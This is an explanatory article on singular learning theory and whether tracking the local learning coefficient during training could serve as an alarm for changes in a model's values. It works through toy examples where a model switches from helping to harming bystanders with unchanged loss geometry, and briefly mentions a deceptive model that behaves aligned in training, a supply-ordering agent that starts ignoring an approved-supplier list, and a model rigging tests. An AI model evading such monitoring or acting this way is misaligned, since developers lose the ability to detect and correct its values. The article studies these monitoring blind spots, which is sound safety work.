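# Changes in a model's values that measurements of loss-landscape geometry would miss

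## Loss landscapes and the local learning coefficient

A neural network is a function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does well on a large set of examples. Developers would like to know when something important changes inside the network during training, especially its values, meaning what it tends to pursue, favour or refuse. These changes are hard to see in the weights themselves, since a large model has billions of them and no single one means much. Some researchers hope to detect them by tracking the shape of the loss landscape, a surface that describes how well the network would do if its weights were slightly different, and looking closer whenever that shape changes. However, a model's values might change while the shape stays the same. Judging how serious this problem is takes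 a little mathematics, mostly from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does. For a language model it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero. Each step of training computes a small change in the weights that would lower the loss on a handful of examples, then applies it. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

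The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the model's weights, with the data held fixed. With two weights, it can be drawn as a surface whose height at each point is the loss. The landscape for a billion weights can't be drawn, but the terms "slope", "valley" and "lowest point" still apply. A checkpoint is one point in the landscape, and training is a path that mostly goes downhill.

A network has a loss landscape only with respect to a particular distribution of data. Consider a toy network that receives two numbers x and y and outputs a·x + b·y, where a and b are its weights. Let the right answer always be 0 and let the loss be the average squared error. If x and y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is a² + b², which depends on both weights. If y is instead 0 in every example, the same network has loss a², and b can take any value without changing the loss.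 Anyone measuring a loss landscape therefore has to choose a data distribution, called the measurement distribution, which may match neither the training data nor what users type in after release.

Developers also use the landscape's dependence on data to steer models. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most techniques for aligning a model with human intentions, such as training on human preferences, work by changing the data that the model effectively learns from, which reshapes the landscape. It also points out that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently on new inputs.

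The loss on a particular set of n examples, written Lₙ, depends partly on which examples were drawn. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) explains that this makes Lₙ an unreliable basis for deciding which weights count as good. The theory therefore uses the population loss, L, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution. In practice, people can only compute Lₙ.

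### Bowls, valleys and crossings

A direction from a minimum is degenerate if the loss along it stays constant or, near the minimum, grows more slowly than a square. The loss a² + b² is shaped like a round bowl, so a step in any direction from its lowest point raises the loss. The loss a², with b free, is shaped like a valley with a level floor. Changing b doesn't change the loss, so the direction of b is degenerate. The loss a⁴ has a milder degeneracy because moving a away from zero raises the loss, but very slowly at first. At a = 0.1, the loss is 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for a².

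Valleys can also cross. Suppose the input x passes through two weights in turn, so that the output is a·b·x, and the right answer is again 0. The loss is then a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The floor consists of two straight valleys that meet at the origin. From there, you can change either a or b without raising the loss, but changing both raises it.

Real networks have a lot of this degeneracy. Many use neurons that pass positive signals through unchanged and block negative ones, and doubling such a neuron's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, treats this sort of symmetry as boring because the network has it whatever it has learned. The interesting degeneracies differ between solutions and reflect how each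 solution performs the task, which is the reason to think that the shape of the landscape might carry information about what is happening inside the network.

The main theorems of classical statistics cover "regular" models, in which every change to the weights changes the model's predictions. Models that violate this assumption are called "singular", and neural networks severely violate it. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over more than two decades, extends classical statistics to singular models.

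### A number for degeneracy

To put a number on degeneracy, count the nearby weights that are almost as good. Start from a local minimum w*, a point with no lower point close by, and fix a small neighbourhood around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in that neighbourhood whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by at most ε. Then make ε smaller and watch how fast the volume shrinks. Watanabe's theory gives the answer as ε approaches zero:

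V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a local version of a quantity of Watanabe's. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the landscape is more degenerate at that point.

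The toy examples can be done by hand. Let a and b each run from −1 to 1.

- For a² + b², the weights within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- For a² with b free, they form a strip of length 2 and width 2√ε. The area is 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For a⁴ with b free, the strip has width 2ε^(1/4). The area is 4ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- For the crossing a²b², a short integral gives an area of 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). The second term wins as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/2 again but m = 2, which is where the logarithm in the general formula comes from.

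| Loss | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.00000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² (bowl) | 0.000314 | 0.0000000314 | 1 |
| a² (valley) | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 1/2 |
| a²b² (crossing) | 0.22 | 0.0041 | 1/2 |
| a⁴ (flatter valley) | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1/4 |

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) spells out a simple counting rule for λ when the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight. A weight that enters as a square adds 1/2 to λ, one that enters as a fourth power adds 1/4, and one with no effect adds nothing. A regular model with d weights therefore has λ = d/2, and a singular model has a lower λ. The loss 100a² gives a strip ten times narrower than a² does, but λ is 1/2 for both, so λ isn't quite a measure of the basin's width.

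λ depends on the data because the loss does. For example, the toy network that outputs a·x + b·y has λ = 1 at the origin if y varies and λ = 1/2 if y is always 0, even though the weights are the same in both cases.

Researchers also measure geometry with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It captures how sharply the loss curves at a point, but it cannot distinguish a direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power of distance from one in which the loss doesn't grow at all.

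### What λ trades against

The exponent earns its place in the theory through Watanabe's free energy formula, here without its smaller terms:

Fₙ ≈ n · Lₙ(w*) + λ · log n

The formula comes from Bayesian inference, which starts with a spread of belief over all possible weights and updates it on n examples. The free energy, Fₙ, belongs to a whole region of weights around w*, and the lower it is, the more belief ends up in that region. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises a high λ, so the formula trades off accuracy against simplicity, where "simple" means degenerate.

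Which solution has the lower free energy depends on the amount of data. Suppose that one solution has λ = 10 and a rival has λ = 50, and that the rival's loss is lower by 0.01. With few examples, the simpler solution has the lower free energy despite its worse fit. But the fit term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only as log n, so at about 43,000 examples belief shifts to the more complex solution. Under this theory, we should expect learning to proceed in jumps of this kind, with the loss falling and λ rising at each one.

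Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that applying the Bayesian picture to ordinary training has no rigorous justification at present and is a prediction that can be tested. Hoogland and colleagues tested it on small transformers (the design behind today's language models), using the estimated λ to divide training into stages.

### Estimating λ for a real network

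Nobody can compute V(ε) directly in a space of a billion dimensions, and exact formulas are rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the model families that have them, and it is a short list: some mixture models, three-layer networks, restricted Boltzmann machines, deep linear networks and a few others. For everything else people use an estimate. Lau and colleagues designed the usual one, which wanders around near the checkpoint and records how much the loss goes up:

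1. Start at the checkpoint w*.
2. Draw a small batch of examples and take a small step. The step adds together a move downhill on the loss, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise.
3. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of steps, often in several independent runs, and throw away the early part of each run, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the points that remain, and subtract the loss at w*.
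5. Multiply by nβ, where n is the number of examples and β is a setting called the inverse temperature.

The estimate is nβ · (average of Lₙ over the sampled weights − Lₙ(w*)). The noisy walk is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. When run well, it visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)), apart from the effect of the pull, so it spends most of its time where the loss is low. If the region around w* is very degenerate, the walk visits many low-loss weights, the average loss stays close to Lₙ(w*), and the estimate is small.

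We can check this on the toy losses, leaving out the pull. For the valley a², the probability is a bell curve in a, and the average of a² under it is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct λ. For a⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. The bowl is a sum of two squares, each contributing 1/2, so it gives 1.

The number of examples n and the inverse temperature β appear only as the product nβ, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest reading β as adjusting the effective size of the dataset. Setting β = 2 is like updating on every example twice. A larger nβ gives small differences in loss more weight and keeps the walk closer to the minimum. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), this makes the estimate less biased but noisier, while too small an nβ lets the walk cross into a neighbouring basin. Watanabe proved that with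 β = 1/log n, the estimate is right on average as n goes to infinity. For a million examples, that makes nβ about 72,000. In practice, nβ is often far from this value. Hoogland and colleagues used roughly 22 for their language models, which keeps the walk stable but limits how fine a feature of the landscape the estimate can resolve.

The localisation strength, γ, sets how strongly the walk is pulled back to w*. If γ is too small, the walk can reach weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate may even be negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent. If γ is too large, the samples mostly reflect the pull rather than the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 when estimates go wrong. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used γ = 300 and nβ = 30 on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. One estimate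 for the 6.9-billion-weight version took about three and a half hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so measuring a whole series of checkpoints is feasible but takes considerable compute.

The definition of λ requires a local minimum of the population loss, but people apply the estimator throughout training, when a checkpoint usually isn't at one. No choice of settings removes this mismatch. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates this way as long as the localisation was strong enough, though they call it surprising that the method works far from any minimum. They leave open what the estimate means there. One possibility they suggest is that it is the λ of a different surface, on which the checkpoint is a critical point.

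The reliability of these estimates has to be judged partly by experiment. The best test uses deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Their exact coefficients are known, and Lau and colleagues recovered them accurately in networks with up to 100 million weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that nobody has proved the sampling should work. The existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the slope of the landscape grows, and deep linear networks provably violate this assumption. In their own tests on a small transformer, too large a step size could make the plain sampler return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning sign, whereas a version that adapts its steps to each weight failed visibly.

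For language models, there are no exact values to compare the estimates with, so Urdshals and colleagues checked them indirectly. They rounded the weights of Pythia models more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, reasoning that a more degenerate model should tolerate coarser rounding. Over much of training, the fineness of rounding that a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ. This is encouraging, but both quantities also rise during training, which alone would produce a good part of the match. Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between the estimated and true values. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that most applications can tolerate such a gap because they depend more on whether λ has risen or fallen between checkpoints than on its exact size.

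## The argument for a geometric alarm, and what counts as a miss

If λ can reveal that something changed between two checkpoints, developers could use it as an alarm. They might estimate λ every thousand training steps and flag any checkpoint whose estimate differs from the previous one by more than a set amount. People would then examine the flagged checkpoints with tests that take too many resources to run routinely.

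The proposal goes back to *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a 2023 research agenda that came out of a meeting between specialists in singular learning theory and people working on AI alignment. They wanted to detect changes in a network's internal structure during training and trace them to particular weights, so that evaluators would know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could then prevent misaligned values from forming, or abort the training run. Timaeus, a nonprofit pursuing this agenda, hopes it will lead to evaluation tools that prevent dangerous "capabilities, values, and behaviors" from developing.

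In *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Timaeus founders Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, host Nathan Labenz describes a mistake that such an alarm might catch. While training its Claude 4 models, Anthropic accidentally left out a dataset about harmful system prompts. (A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation begins.) The model learned to follow these harmful instructions instead of refusing them. Anthropic found the problem by testing the model's behaviour, and fixed it. But such a test only works if someone thinks to run it. Hoogland and colleagues point out that measuring λ requires less foresight, because it can reveal a change before anyone understands the mechanism behind it.

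### Four premises

The case for the alarm rests on four premises:

1. A value-relevant change alters the network's internal computation.
2. That alteration changes the local geometry of the loss on the measurement distribution.
3. The change in geometry is larger than the noise in the estimate.
4. The change is concentrated enough in time for the rule to flag it.

If all four premises hold, the alarm goes off. A miss is a value-relevant change that the alarm doesn't flag, and it can happen if just one premise fails. The alarm may still go off by luck if something else in the network changes at the same time. That wouldn't count as a miss, although investigators who found the other change first might stop looking before they found the change in values.

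The first premise, that a network's tendencies can't change during training unless its computation does, is the safest, because the network's weights determine how likely it is to give each response to each input. But the premise doesn't require the change in computation to be large. For example, a network might contain complex machinery for predicting what will please or harm someone, and a small change near the output could switch it from pleasing people to harming them.

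The second premise is much less certain. λ depends on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. If a network begins to compute its answers in a new way, different weights matter, so the loss should respond differently. Hoogland says in the podcast that a model might learn either of two algorithms that look identical on the training data, and that "maybe" their surroundings in the loss landscape differ. They may not differ, because λ is computed from the same measurement data as the loss. For example, in the toy network a·x + b·y with y always 0, λ is the same for every value of b, even though b affects the output whenever y is not 0.

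The last two premises depend on the measurement method as well as the network. More sampling makes the estimate less noisy, and comparing checkpoints further apart can catch a slower change. According to *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the whole agenda could fail if only a few large structures form suddenly while almost everything else builds up gradually, or if sudden changes happen almost constantly and nobody can sort the important ones from the rest. Murfet says in the podcast that nobody really expects to see hundreds of very clear steps in the measurements of a large model, so finding structure there would take tools sensitive to different kinds of change.

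### What counts as a value-relevant change

A value-relevant change is a change in what the model tends to pursue, favour or refuse on some inputs it could receive, whether or not anyone measures those inputs. More precisely, let w and w′ be the model's weights at two checkpoints. For each input x, we group the possible responses by what the model would pursue, favour or refuse in giving them, ignoring differences in wording or quality. Let q(x) be the model's probabilities for these groups at w, and q′(x) its probabilities for them at w′. A value-relevant change has happened between the two checkpoints if q(x) and q′(x) differ by more than some tolerance δ for at least one x that the model could receive.

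The tolerance is needed because almost every training step shifts every probability a little. With δ = 0.05, a rise from 1% to 2% in the chance of refusing a request doesn't count, but a rise from 1% to 30% does. For a model that acts on its own, x includes its entire input, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions.

Suppose a model learns to solve integrals that it used to get wrong. It was trying to give the correct answer before and it still is, so this change of skill isn't value-relevant. It would be if the model also began to use the skill for a different purpose, such as rigging a test that it used to take honestly. A change of style, such as shorter sentences, isn't value-relevant either. But what looks like a change of style can include a change in what the model favours, as when it becomes warmer by agreeing with whatever the user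 believes.

A new refusal counts if the shift is larger than δ, whether or not the developers wanted it. Safety training is supposed to produce value-relevant changes, and an alarm that flagged them would be working correctly.

The hardest case is a goal that differs only in situations the model hasn't yet met. Imagine a model that orders supplies for a company, which keeps a list of approved suppliers. At one checkpoint it picks the cheapest approved supplier, and at a later one it picks the cheapest supplier, approved or not. If the cheapest supplier has always been on the list, both checkpoints place the same orders. Their orders will first differ when an unapproved supplier offers the lowest price. Under the definition, the value-relevant change happened when the weights changed, not when the orders first differed, because the model could have met such an offer all along.

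Under this definition, no finite set of tests can rule out a value-relevant change, although a single input can prove that one has happened. The definition may also be too broad for practical use, since almost any two checkpoints will differ by more than δ on some odd input. Developers would probably have to restrict x to situations where something is at stake.

### One behaviour, several algorithms

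The supply-ordering model is an example of underspecification, meaning the training data don't single out one solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make this problem central to their position paper. They argue that when two networks do equally well in training but behave differently on new inputs, it is because their internal algorithms differ. Several algorithms may score equally well on the training set or an evaluation, so anyone who cares how a model will behave in a new context has to study its internal structure. Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* includes the extreme case of a deceptive model that behaves just like an aligned one during training and misbehaves after release.

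The paper also argues that training may arrive at a bad solution even when the data single out a good one. In the earlier example, the simpler solution (λ = 10) could be a shortcut that meets the developers' specification on most training examples, while the other (λ = 50) follows it in full, including exceptions and edge cases. The free energy formula then favours the shortcut until there are enough examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect such shortcuts to be available because spelling out human values takes many rules and fine distinctions. They treat the argument as a proof of concept because it comes from Bayesian inference.

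For an alarm, the shortcut is the easier problem. Its λ differs from that of the intended solution by 40, so a model that moved from one to the other would change in a way the alarm could detect. Underspecification is harder, because two solutions with the same loss may also have the same λ. λ can distinguish them only if its values differ. Otherwise, the alarm is no better than the evaluations it was supposed to improve on.

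Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections to their programme. The first is that AI developers can keep relying on trial and error, as they have so far. The researchers reply that engineers improved the steam engine by tinkering until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary for safety. The analogy is a fair reason to want some theory of how networks generalise, but it doesn't favour this theory over others. The second objection is that nobody will manage to understand networks deeply enough. The researchers point to recent progress in finding interpretable structure inside language models, but concede that the understanding needed for safety may well be out of reach. An alarm would require less understanding, because its users need to know only that something has changed to start investigating.

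They also describe reinforcement learning as a challenge, because a model that learns from the results of its own actions influences its own training data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) has since extended λ and the free energy formula to that setting.

### Stages in two small transformers

The best evidence for the alarm comes from Hoogland and colleagues. They trained two transformers: a language model with about 3 million weights and a model with about 50,000 weights that learned a form of regression. They estimated λ throughout training, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary at each plateau, where the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. This divided each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the models' behaviour and inner workings that coincided with the stages.

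| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The language model learned which word tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use word positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Components formed that look back at the previous word |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Further components formed that continue repeated sequences |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | Nothing significant |
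| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The regression model learned the best guess that ignores earlier examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to work out the rule from earlier examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It improved on typical inputs and got worse on outlying ones |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same trend continued |
| LR5 | from 320,000 | Nothing significant |

The match between stages and changes is often specific. For example, Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the language model used word positions by deleting that information. The deletion made almost no difference before step 900, but raised the loss from then on. The components that formed in LM3 and LM4 are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Together they let the model detect that a sequence has begun to repeat and predict that it will continue as before, so the model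 gets better at completing an unusual surname once it has appeared in the text.

The stages were also fairly reproducible. In five training runs with different random starting points, the regression model went through the same five stages each time. The language model repeated its first four stages, but its last stage split further in three of the runs. Statistics from the Hessian missed three of the regression model's four boundaries. The loss curve clearly showed the first two of those four, so λ added only the last two.

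LR3 and LR4 are the most relevant stages for an alarm, because they include a change on unusual inputs. In the regression task, each input x is a list of four numbers, and the answer y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The model sees several pairs of x and y and has to predict the next y. The weights are different in every sequence, so the model has to infer them from the earlier pairs.

Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the model's predictions on typical sequences kept improving. Hoogland and colleagues also tested the model on outlying sequences, made by multiplying the variance of the inputs by a factor g, and found that it got worse on those with g above roughly 3. Sequences this large can occur in training but are extremely rare. A sequence contains eight inputs, or 32 numbers, whose squares normally add up to about 32. At g = 3.2 they add up to about 102, and fewer than one ordinary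 sequence in ten million reaches that total. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ on about a million ordinary sequences, so their data probably didn't include any this large.

Yet the estimated λ fell sharply during these stages. Hoogland and colleagues found a likely reason in the network's last normalisation step, which rescales each of 64 internal signals by its own weight. Many of these weights went to zero, so the model's prediction depended on only a handful of signals. Many other weights then no longer affected the output, which makes the landscape more degenerate. They don't show that this collapse also caused the bad predictions on large inputs. If it did, that would explain how a measurement on ordinary data could change along with behaviour on inputs that almost never appeared in that data.

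This is encouraging for the second premise, but the model's performance on typical sequences was also changing, and that alone might have changed the geometry on the measurement data. A change that affects only the outlying inputs would be a tougher test. Also, every change in the table, including the decline at regression, is a gain or loss of skill, so neither model provides an example of a value-relevant change.

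A related experiment bears more directly on whether λ differs between algorithms. According to Timaeus's review of its 2024 work, researchers trained transformers on the same kind of regression but drew the rules from a fixed list. The models memorised short lists, but with long lists they learned a general method that also works for rules not on the list. With lists of intermediate length, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. The two algorithms had different estimated values of λ, and memorising became more complex as the list grew. In the podcast, however, Hoogland notes that memorising always performs better on the training task. The loss could therefore distinguish the two algorithms as well, and the experiment does not show how λ behaves when the losses are equal.

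### What the stage results leave open

Hoogland and colleagues expect only certain "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of the ability to learn from earlier examples, to affect λ enough to produce separate stages. They found nothing significant in LM5 and LR5, and they don't claim to have found every interesting development in the other stages. Their tests may have missed some changes, and others may have been too small to see in the λ curve. They also haven't established that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, or the reverse.

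The study provides limited evidence about misses because Hoogland and colleagues started from the stages and looked for changes that matched them. They found such changes in eight of the ten stages, which suggests that a real change has often occurred when λ moves. To estimate how often an alarm would miss value-relevant changes, researchers would have to start with a list of known changes of that kind and count how many moved λ.

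Monitoring a training run in progress also differs from dividing up a finished one. A plateau can be recognised only once the curve starts moving again, and smoothing uses checkpoints from both sides of each point. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how close to zero the slope has to be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the evidence for λ as largely retrospective: researchers match its movements to known events after training, and nobody has yet shown that it can predict a transition. An alarm doesn't need to predict a change if it goes off soon afterwards, but that too would have to be tested on changes the researchers don't already know about.

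Barez and colleagues also warn that a smooth loss curve is no evidence that nothing changed. A model may acquire many separate abilities abruptly, but if it acquires them at different times, their combined loss can still decline smoothly. The same caution seems to apply to λ, which is also a single number for the whole network and all of the measurement data.

### Unchanged, too faint, or not flagged

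Misses come in three kinds, with different remedies. To compare them, suppose that repeated estimates of λ at the same checkpoint have a standard deviation of 4, close to the 4.2 that Hoogland and colleagues report for their regression model. If the errors are independent, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 5.7. Suppose also that the rule flags any difference above 17 between neighbouring checkpoints. When there is no real change, it will raise a false alarm in about 3 comparisons out of 1,000.

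In the first kind of miss, the model's values shift but the geometry stays exactly the same. For example, λ is 100 both before and after. More sampling can't help because there is no difference to find, so the developers would have to measure on different data. In a milder version, the landscape changes but λ doesn't, as when a² becomes 100a². A measure of curvature such as the Hessian could detect that change.

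In the second kind of miss, the geometry changes by less than the noise. If λ goes from 100 to 101, for example, the rule is hardly more likely to trigger the alarm than if nothing had happened. More sampling does help here, but the developers would need nearly 300 times as many independent estimates at each checkpoint to make a difference of 1 stand out as clearly as a difference of 17 did before.

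In the third kind of miss, the estimates are good enough but the rule doesn't flag the change. If λ rises from 100 to 140 by 1 per checkpoint, each comparison between neighbouring checkpoints looks like noise, though the total rise is seven times the standard deviation of a single comparison. Comparing each checkpoint with a much older one would catch the change. But λ also moves a lot in ordinary training, as it did for 280,000 steps in LR3 and LR4, so this rule would also flag many periods in which only the model's skills had changed.

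## Changes on inputs the measurement never samples

A model's values can change without altering the geometry at all if the change affects only inputs that are missing from the measurement data. To see this in the earlier toy network with two weights, let its output be a score for each available option, and let the model pick the option with the highest score. The score is

f = a·x₁ + b·x₂

Here x₁ is what the user would gain from the option, x₂ is what a bystander would gain, and a and b are the model's weights. A negative x₂ means the option would harm the bystander. None of the options in the measurement data affects a bystander, so x₂ is always 0 there. If the right score is x₁ and x₁² averages 1, the loss is (a − 1)².

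Suppose a stays at 1 during training while b moves from 1 to −1, and the model gets two options at each checkpoint. Option A gives the user 1 and the bystander 0.5. Option B gives the user 1.2 and takes 0.5 from the bystander.

| | b = 1 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of option A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of option B | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Loss on the measurement data | 0 | 0 |
| Slope along a and b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
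| Curvature along a and b | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The model used to pick A, which helps bystanders, and now picks B, which harms them. Every geometric measure in the table is unchanged. The loss doesn't depend on b, so the landscape around the second checkpoint is an exact copy of the landscape around the first, shifted by 2 in the direction of b.

The estimates of λ match as well. If the sampler ran from both checkpoints with the same batches of data and the same random noise, the two walks would have the same value of a and be exactly 2 apart in b at every step, so their losses would be the same. The estimates would still match with more samples, a different nβ or a weaker pull towards the checkpoint.

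If the training data also lack bystanders, the loss has no slope in b, so minimizing it doesn't change b. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step, could still move b towards 0 and make the model indifferent to bystanders. A reversal is more likely when the training data include bystanders and the measurement data don't. For example, a developer might keep estimating λ on the same sample of web text while training the model on new tasks. If those tasks reward harming bystanders, b will fall while the estimates on web text stay the same.

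A sample can also miss the relevant inputs by chance. If one input in ten million involves a bystander, a random sample of a million inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none.

### When a miss is exact

For a general network, let v be the weights that change between two checkpoints, from v₀ to v₁, and let u be the rest. The landscape looks the same from both checkpoints if

L(u + s, v₀ + t) = L(u + s, v₁ + t)

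for all small changes s and t. The simplest way to meet this condition is for v to have no effect on any measured output throughout the change, even if the other weights shift a little. Slope, curvature and λ must then all agree, because they depend only on the loss near the checkpoint.

v must have no effect on the measured outputs even if the other weights shift a little. Suppose that two weights b and c affect the measured outputs only through their product, and that c is 0. Changing b alone doesn't change those outputs. But the effect of moving c slightly away from 0 depends on b, so b influences the shape of the landscape. So for an exact miss, if we write the measured outputs as a power series in small changes to the weights, v can't appear in any term, including terms that combine it with other weights.

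A ReLU neuron's output weight can change without affecting the measurement if the neuron outputs 0 on every measured input and still does after small changes to its parameters. For example, suppose a network outputs x + b·max(0, x − 10) and the measured values of x never exceed 5. The second term is 0 on all of them and stays 0 if the threshold moves from 10 to 9.9, so b could take any value without affecting the measurement. If the measured inputs went up to 9.99, the same move would switch the neuron on for some of them, and b would affect the geometry.

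In practice, the sampler stays close to the starting weights. With the localisation strength of 300 that Urdshals and colleagues used on Pythia, a weight that doesn't affect the loss typically moves about 0.06 from its starting value, so the sampler would essentially never move a threshold from 10 to 5.

Many language models use smooth neurons whose output is never exactly 0 over a whole range of inputs. The GELU, a popular type, turns an input of −5 into about −0.0000014. A weight behind such a neuron therefore technically affects the measured outputs, and λ may reflect that effect because it is defined by a limit, but an estimate of λ made with ordinary settings would not.

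### Why a good fit leaves other inputs open

Underspecification is the same problem in training: the loss doesn't depend on the network's outputs for inputs outside the training data.

This leaves those outputs open only if the network is flexible enough to change them while keeping its outputs on the training data fixed. A straight-line model isn't, because two points determine the whole line. Even a very flexible network's outputs would be fixed everywhere if it were built from analytic functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and the data filled a solid region of the input space, because two analytic functions that agree throughout a region agree everywhere. A training set doesn't fill a region because it is a finite collection of points, and even the possible inputs to a language model are strings of text with gaps between them.

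A network with a million weights and 1,000 measured outputs has at least 999,000 independent directions in which a small step leaves those outputs unchanged to first order. For a large language model, comparing the number of weights and outputs may not guarantee any such directions, because each prediction assigns a probability to tens of thousands of possible words and the outputs can outnumber the weights. The model may still have many of these directions, but that has to be shown in some other way.

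*Statistically Meaningful Geometry (SMG) Beyond the Euclidean Paradigm* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on a similar split between directions in weight space that change a model's predicted distribution and internal directions that don't. It treats the internal directions as redundant capacity. This is reasonable for a true symmetry, such as swapping two neurons along with all their connections, because the model then behaves the same on every input. It would be a mistake for a weight like b in the scoring model, which looks redundant only because the data contain no bystanders. The paper also claims a limit on how much predictions can vary outside the training distribution, but that limit applies to networks trained with a filter the paper proposes, so it doesn't cover ordinary training.

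In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The theory in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* estimates how well a new policy would do from episodes that older policies produced, giving more weight to episodes that the new policy is more likely to produce. This works only if the older policies had some chance of producing every episode that the new one could, which the theory explicitly assumes. If the older policies never turned right at a junction, for example, their episodes contain no information about what happens after a right turn.

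What a network does on other inputs therefore depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, as well as the data. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, includes the question of which algorithm training selects out of the many that fit the data. Levine also describes an imaginary tool for proving inequalities that passes tests on withheld examples because they reuse the forms and substitutions in the training set. Estimating λ on those examples would also miss how the tool behaves on inequalities that need other forms or substitutions.

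### How shared weights can reveal a change

The scoring model makes exact misses look easier than they are, because b does only one job. Most weights in a real network affect the outputs for many different inputs. To see why that matters, put the bystander's gain through a neuron that could also respond to other things:

f = a·x₁ + b·(x₂ + c·x₃ + d·x₄)

The bracket is the neuron. Its weights c and d set how strongly it responds to x₃ and x₄, two irrelevant features of the options, and b sets how strongly the neuron affects the score. As before, x₂ is always 0 in the measurement data and the right score is x₁. If x₁, x₃ and x₄ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

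L = (a − 1)² + b²·(c² + d²)

Suppose that a = 1 and c = d = 0, so that the neuron responds only to bystanders. Every measured score is then correct, whatever b is. But λ does depend on b:

- At b = 0 the neuron is disconnected, so c and d can change freely. The first term of the loss contributes 1/2 to λ and the second contributes another 1/2, which makes λ = 1.
- At b = 1 any change in c or d spoils the measured scores. Each of them now contributes 1/2, as does a, so λ = 3/2.

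As b goes from 0 to 1, the model gains a new value, concern for bystanders. Its measured outputs stay the same but become more fragile, because small errors in the neuron's weights now affect them. In this case, λ reveals the new value even though the measurement data contain no bystanders.

However, λ is also 3/2 at b = −1, so if a model that already cares about bystanders switches from helping them to harming them, λ is the same before and after. λ drops to 1 as b passes through 0, but a developer would have to save a checkpoint close to that moment to detect the drop. The same problem applies to the earlier worry about a small change near the output that turns pleasing people into harming them. Learning to predict what will please or harm someone could easily affect λ, but reversing how the model uses those predictions might not.

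### The mouse, the corner and the cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* provides a test with trained networks, and the change it studies is closer to a change in values than any in Hoogland and colleagues' transformers. A mouse moves around a 13×13 grid whose outer ring is wall, leaving 11×11 open cells, one of which contains cheese. At each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right. The episode ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. In the main runs, reaching the cheese in T steps earns a reward of 0.98^(T−1), so shorter routes earn more.

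A convolutional network receives a picture of the grid and outputs a probability for each move. Regret replaces the loss. It is the average reward of the best possible policy minus that of the mouse's policy.

The researchers put the cheese in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a random cell with probability α. The mouse always starts in a random cell. With α = 0.6, training typically goes through three phases, each with its own policy. The researchers estimated λ at six checkpoints per phase in 25 training runs, using levels drawn in the same way as the training levels.

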